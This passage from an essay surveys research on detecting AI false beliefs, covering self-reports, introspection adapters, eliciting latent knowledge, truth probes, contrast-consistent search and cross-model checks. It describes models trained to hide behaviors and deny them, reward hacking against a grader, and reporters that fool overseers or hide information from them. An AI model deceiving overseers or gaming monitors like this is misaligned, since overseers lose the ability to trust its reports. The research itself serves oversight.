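Even well-calibrated confidence helps only if somebody acts on it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can be well calibrated and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes. An agent might likewise report 60% confidence in a command and run it anyway.

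### The case for asking anyway

Self-reports are easy to collect and can contain information that is hard to get in other ways. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judges a model's explanation by how much it helps another model predict the first model's answers to similar questions, and finds that explanations help. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models edit a text so that their own answer about it should change, then checks whether the answer changes. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Young found no strong relationship between model size and acknowledging hints, so larger models may be better at some kinds of self-report but not others.

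The reliability of a model's reports about its own beliefs can depend as much on how people ask as on the model. Casademunt and colleagues found that censored models could identify their own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model, as long as the researchers presented the answers as someone else's. When the researchers asked for a confession instead, one model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

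Developers can also train models to report their faults. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave hundreds of copies of a model different known behaviors, such as downplaying fire risks. They trained a single add-on that made each copy describe its own behavior, and attached it to models that had not been used to train it. One test used 56 models that had hidden behaviors and had been trained to deny them. An investigating agent identified the behavior 59% of the time with the add-on and 53% with the next-best tool.

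The add-on often reports faults that aren't there, especially ones from its own training. It can also miss a model's overall aim. On a model trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 specific behaviors, compared with 2 when it wasn't used, but it never revealed the aim of getting high grades.

The confessions in Li and colleagues' experiments were more precise, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases. However, the model's hidden goals were written in its instructions, where it could read them. A goal acquired in training, or a false belief the model had never put into words, might be much harder to report. The training also left the model just as able to pursue its hidden goals, so it helps only if somebody asks the model about them.

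### Turning a report into evidence

A report is evidence of a fault only if the system is more likely to give it when the fault exists than when it doesn't. Before its honesty training, GPT-4.1 denied having a hidden goal whether or not it had one, so its denials weren't evidence either way. Shenoy and colleagues' tests included two models trained to hide their abilities. With the add-on, 33% of these models' answers admitted to something like this, compared with 15.8% of answers from models with other faults. If an overseer thought there was a 10% chance that a model was hiding its abilities, one such admission should raise that to about 19%. Asking the same model again would add less evidence, because its answers may share the same error.

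Overseers can measure these rates by planting known faults in some systems and asking the same questions of systems with and without them. The tests should resemble the cases where people will use the reports, because results change a lot with wording and with the source of a model's information. Such tests can't show what a model would say if it recognized a planted fault as a test.

Individual claims are easier to check. If Gemma's explanation for an error is that the names "max" and "min" were misleading, somebody can rename them and test Gemma on the program description again. Karvonen and colleagues automated such investigations for about $1 to $2 each. They treated the explanations as possibly wrong and relied only on the effects of changing the prompt. They also used the results to train models to predict whether a given change would alter the models' own behavior, and these predictions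 improved on new kinds of prompts, including prompts with planted hints. Training models to give open-ended explanations had mixed results.

When a system sincerely believes something false about the world, the belief has to be checked against the world. If a garage robot wrongly reports that the gray box on its back is an old battery pack, making the robot more honest, more introspective or better calibrated may only give its owner a clearer account of the mistake. The owner can find out what the box does by pressing the stop button with the box connected, then with it disconnected, and watching whether the motors stop each time.

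## Can overseers find false beliefs without asking the system?

To find a false belief, overseers have to work out what the system believes and then check whether the belief is true. Reading the system's internal activations can help with the first task but usually not with the second. Even a perfect reading of the garage robot's activations would show only that it believes the gray box is a battery pack, not whether the box is one.

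Most research has focused on finding out what a system believes. In the best-known version of this problem, the system's beliefs are right and its overseers are wrong, but the same difficulty arises when the system is mistaken.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the problem with a thought experiment in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor inside the AI takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show. The AI then carries out the actions whose predicted video people would like best.

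Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond while a screen in front of the camera shows a film of it sitting on its pedestal. The predictor must represent the screen in some way, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted that the camera would go on showing a diamond. Getting the AI to report such facts, which are hidden from the people asking, is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

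An obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on simple cases where they can be sure of the answer, including cases of obvious tampering. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

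| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief takes it behind a convincing screen | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

A case that would fool people can't appear in the training data with a correct label, because people write the labels. In all other cases, the honest reporter and the human simulator give identical answers, so they have the same training loss and training doesn't favor the honest one. If people make mistakes in their labels, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

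More cameras would help people label more cases correctly. Christiano and colleagues think adding them is sensible but may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system. They also dislike the idea of people installing more and more sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves formal versions of the argument. It calls an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is what the agent considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances will simulate the evaluator. Even when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the result may be a simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere and the training method does not favour one equally capable agent over another.

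The second result does not rule out training methods that favor honest agents. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for such methods and received 197 proposals. One of them uses the speed at which the screen goes up. The camera records the screen going up unless it happens between two frames. A tiny change in speed therefore makes a human simulator switch from "It's gone" to "It's there," while a direct translator gives the same answer at both speeds. Developers could penalize reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state has barely changed.

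The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences, and inserting the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but reverses its meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then have to change abruptly too. Another proposal rewards a reporter for answers that help a second AI with some task, since true information should be useful. But the reporter could hide useful information in its choice of wording while giving false answers.

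In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The center found a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals for doing this. These counterexamples only have to be possible, so they show that none of the methods is guaranteed to work, but some might still work in practice.

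Even a perfect direct translator would pass on the predictor's false beliefs. If the predictor wrongly believed that the diamond was safe, the translator would report that it was safe. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers are also true if an agent is capable enough and has enough information, but a system that people need to stop may not meet those conditions.

### Reading activations with a probe

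The theorems of Friedl and colleagues concern training that depends only on how an agent behaves. Researchers can also look inside it. A *probe* is a small classifier that they train on a model's activations, usually in four steps:

1. Collect statements that people know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, *h*.
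3. Subtract the average list, μ, so that only the differences between statements remain.
4. Find a list of weights, *w*, that makes the following probability high for true statements and low for false ones:

P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

To compute w · (h − μ), the probe subtracts μ from the activations h, multiplies each result by its weight, and adds up the products. A total of 2 gives a probability of about 88%, and a total of −2 gives about 12%. The weights define a "truth direction," and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it.

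A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples, which may not be truth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From the fourth layer on, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But up to the tenth layer, they misclassified almost all negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A probe that had learned only whether the city is in the country named would make the same errors.

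Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement. For arithmetic, the signal appeared only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to multi-step problems. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier probes that also failed on negations, which led critics to suspect that the probes had found features that merely correlated with truth in the training examples.

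How well a probe works also depends on the range of examples it was trained on. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But on cases where a model changed its answer to agree with a user, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every kind, including these cases. The activations therefore contained the information, but finding it required examples of the right kind, and overseers can't supply examples of a kind of error they haven't thought of.

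*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it. This is a particular concern for plausible errors, because a sincere false belief will often be coherent and sound likely.

Probes have done much better at catching lies. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used a probe to compare two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one model's denials were false, and the probe told them apart from the other's with an AUROC of 0.995. But such a probe looks for statements that the model itself believes to be false, which excludes sincere mistakes.

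### When the right answer is already inside

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though it represents the right one internally. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on the model's activations separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

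Most of this information was also available without a probe. Before answering, a model computes a score for each possible word. "Yes" always had a higher score than "no," but the gap tended to be smaller when the conclusion was invalid. Ranking the conclusions by this gap gave an AUROC of 0.89. Requiring a larger gap before counting the answer as "yes" raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and adding four worked examples to the prompt raised it to about 82%.

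Villuri and colleagues also tested the model on a maze task, where it had to judge whether an ant would end up at a given position. When the path was too long for the model to follow, the AUROC was 0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the gap between the scores. The model had apparently not worked out the answer, so there was little for any method to recover. A wrong belief about the relay could be like either case. A probe might reveal the conflict if the robot's activations somewhere represent the gray box as a relay, but closer reading of the activations won't help if they represent it only as a battery pack.

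### Searching for consistency

An ordinary probe needs labels, and people can't correctly label the cases that fool them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No." It records the model's activations for both, then subtracts the average for all the "Yes" statements from one and the average for all the "No" statements from the other. This keeps the probe from simply detecting the last word. The probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No," and the search adjusts its weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all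 the questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to give every statement a probability of 0.5. The second term prevents this, because it is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
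| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Averaged over five models, the search answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own outputs were right 67.2% of the time after an adjustment for their bias toward particular answers, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions paired with wrong answers. The accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the search's accuracy on that model did not fall.

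The loss rewards consistency, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions fits it as well as truth does. For example, p⁺ could be 1 and p⁻ could be 0 for every question that contains the letter *z*, and the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and the smaller one would always be 0, so the loss would be zero. A low loss is therefore no evidence that the search has found the model's knowledge. The result depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations.

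Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with movie reviews that the model had to classify as positive or negative. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. In many runs, the search learned to identify the added word perfectly, while its accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In another test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from an expert called Alice. The search learned to identify Alice's opinion and mostly ignored the review. A reporter built this way would have the same fault as the human simulator in the vault example, because it would report somebody's opinion instead of the facts.

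*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out the method's hidden assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the method has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No." The loss also doesn't indicate which end of the direction means "true." Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better one, which requires known answers, although they suggest a way to settle it without labels.

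Given these results, overseers can't treat consistency as proof, but the search may still suggest what a model represents. They would then have to test that suggestion another way, ideally on a model whose beliefs they already know.

### Models with false beliefs that researchers put there

Researchers can create such a model by giving it a false belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 AI-written documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treated a false claim as true. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

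The belief affected much more than the model's answers to direct questions. The model also used the wrong temperature when writing software for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Most of the implanted beliefs survived a debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. In a separate test on a model that reasons before answering, longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the beliefs. On the cake question, that model noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. This is discouraging for overseers who hope a mistaken system will notice its error if it thinks for longer.

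Slocum and colleagues then applied ordinary truth probes, which classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims had replaced as false. The probes largely succeeded in detecting what the model believed, but they failed to find false beliefs because a false belief gave the same reading as a true one.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model. They trained probes specifically to pick out the false ones, then tested each probe on a topic it hadn't seen. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Some of the successes may have had little to do with belief, because one probe responded partly to how normal a text seemed, and the artificial documents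 contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

Probes can also make a model's belief look firmer than it is. When Slocum and colleagues put a false claim in the model's instructions instead of training the model to believe it, the ordinary probes again mostly classified the claim as true, yet the model often abandoned the claim when challenged.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a model to believe false facts stated in its prompt. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They then put new false facts in the same place. On simple questions, the original model acted on the new fact without mentioning its source 9% of the time. Training on 10,000 facts raised this rate to 86%,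 although the model still abandoned the false facts under pressure more often than models trained on a single fact.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate activations into the words they make it more likely to produce. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong." These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained model they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones. This suggests that the trained model did not internally represent the false fact as false, though the lens would miss doubts represented in some other way.

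Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for acting on a fact without citing the prompt. Its scores improved, but the researchers warn that the scores became harder to trust because the training targeted the same behavior they used to measure belief. A model can score better by believing the fact or by learning not to reveal that it came from the prompt.

Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might train systems to be honest by using readings of a model's internals as feedback, which would avoid the limits of judging by behavior alone. But training a model against a probe may teach it to produce activations that satisfy the probe. Developers who try this would need to keep another measure of belief out of the training to check whether the probe still works.

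### Asking again and asking another model

Overseers can run some checks without access to a system's internals. The simplest is to ask the system the same question several times. If the robot identifies the gray box as a relay in some answers and a battery pack in others, some of those answers must be wrong.

Checking whether a system's answers vary misses errors that it repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, generated 15 extra answers to each question and called an error *self-consistent* if all of them repeated it. On science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, a detector based on variation between answers had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for self-consistent errors. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so the check becomes less useful as models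 improve.

Asking about the same belief in different ways can catch some errors that repeating one question misses. One of Slocum and colleagues' models had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. An overseer who had tried both tasks would have noticed the contradiction. Beliefs that fit better with the rest of a model's knowledge showed fewer such contradictions.

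Overseers can also compare the system with another model. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. So they had a second model read the first model's answers and trained a probe on the second model's activations. For self-consistent errors on the science questions, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B alone had an AUROC of 0.79. Adding the probe on the second model raised it to 0.87.

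A larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 350 models and found less encouraging results. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

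The two findings can both be true because they measure different things. Suppose one model makes 100 errors, and a second model is also wrong on 40 of those questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 40, they share 24 errors, and comparing their answers exposes the other 76. If the second model is wrong on only 16 of the questions, they share about 10 errors at the same rate. A second model is therefore most useful where it correctly answers questions the first gets wrong.

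Disagreement between models shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. Agreement can mislead people who treat it as confirmation. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, partly because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake.

### Scoring predictions

All of these methods compare a system with itself, with other models or with labels that people already have. A more direct test is to record what the system predicts and compare it with what happens. Overseers can use the system's predictions this way without trusting them, and may not even need to ask for them. For example, a garage robot that chooses between plans has to estimate how many boxes each plan would let it sort by noon, so its owner could log the estimates and count the boxes.

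Suppose a system makes 100 predictions, gives each a 99% chance of being right, and gets 10 wrong. If its confidence were justified and the cases were independent, the chance of 10 or more errors would be

Σ (from k = 10 to 100) C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k) ≈ 0.000000076

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* predictions are wrong. That is about 1 in 13 million. The owner can safely conclude that the system is overconfident, without knowing anything about how it works.

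It matters a great deal whether the errors are independent. Suppose the 100 predictions came in ten batches of ten, and each batch relied on a single sensor reading, so that its predictions were either all right or all wrong. If each reading had a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least ten errors would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Overseers can reduce the problem by spreading their tests over different days, places and sensors.

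Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A system that is wrong 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 100 predictions in a row right. False beliefs that matter only in rare situations are even harder to detect. If a false belief makes a difference in one case in 1,000, there is less than a 10% chance that 100 randomly chosen cases will include one where it matters.

Overseers can do better by choosing tests where a suspected false belief and the truth predict different results. For example, they can press the stop button with the gray box disconnected. They learn more from one such trial than from months of counting boxes, but someone must first suspect that the system has a false belief about the gray box.

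People also have to be able to observe the outcome independently. The AI in the vault could correctly predict every frame of the video for years after the diamond was gone, so scoring those predictions would only increase people's trust in it. The robot that records "put it on the shelf" and "put it in the trash" as the same action predicts its own records perfectly, so people will notice the mistake only if they look in the trash.

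### False beliefs that escape

| Check | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on labeled statements | The belief resembles the training examples, and the probe tracks belief and not plausibility or wording |
| Consistency-based search | The model's knowledge is the most prominent feature that fits the loss |
| Repeated answers | The error varies from one answer to the next |
| Comparison with another model | The other model is right, or wrong in a different way |
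| Scored predictions | The tests include cases where the belief matters, and people can observe the outcome independently |

The first two checks can at best show what a system believes, so someone still has to compare those beliefs with the facts. Together, the five checks can catch many kinds of error, because another model may not share an error that the system repeats in every answer, and an error both models share may still lead to a prediction that fails.

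All of these checks can miss a false belief if it is plausible, stable and common to many models, and has not yet affected anything people measure. Suppose a widely copied repair manual mislabels the gray box as a battery pack, and every available model has learned from it. A probe classifies the robot's belief as true. The robot gives the same answer every time, and other models give that answer too. Its predictions about boxes come true every day, because the gray box's function doesn't affect them until somebody presses the stop button.

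The owner could test the button before an emergency, but some beliefs can't be tested in advance. An agent may be wrong about how a region's power grid will respond the first time software takes full control of it. If the engineers' simulations contain the same error, the first real test will come when the software takes control.
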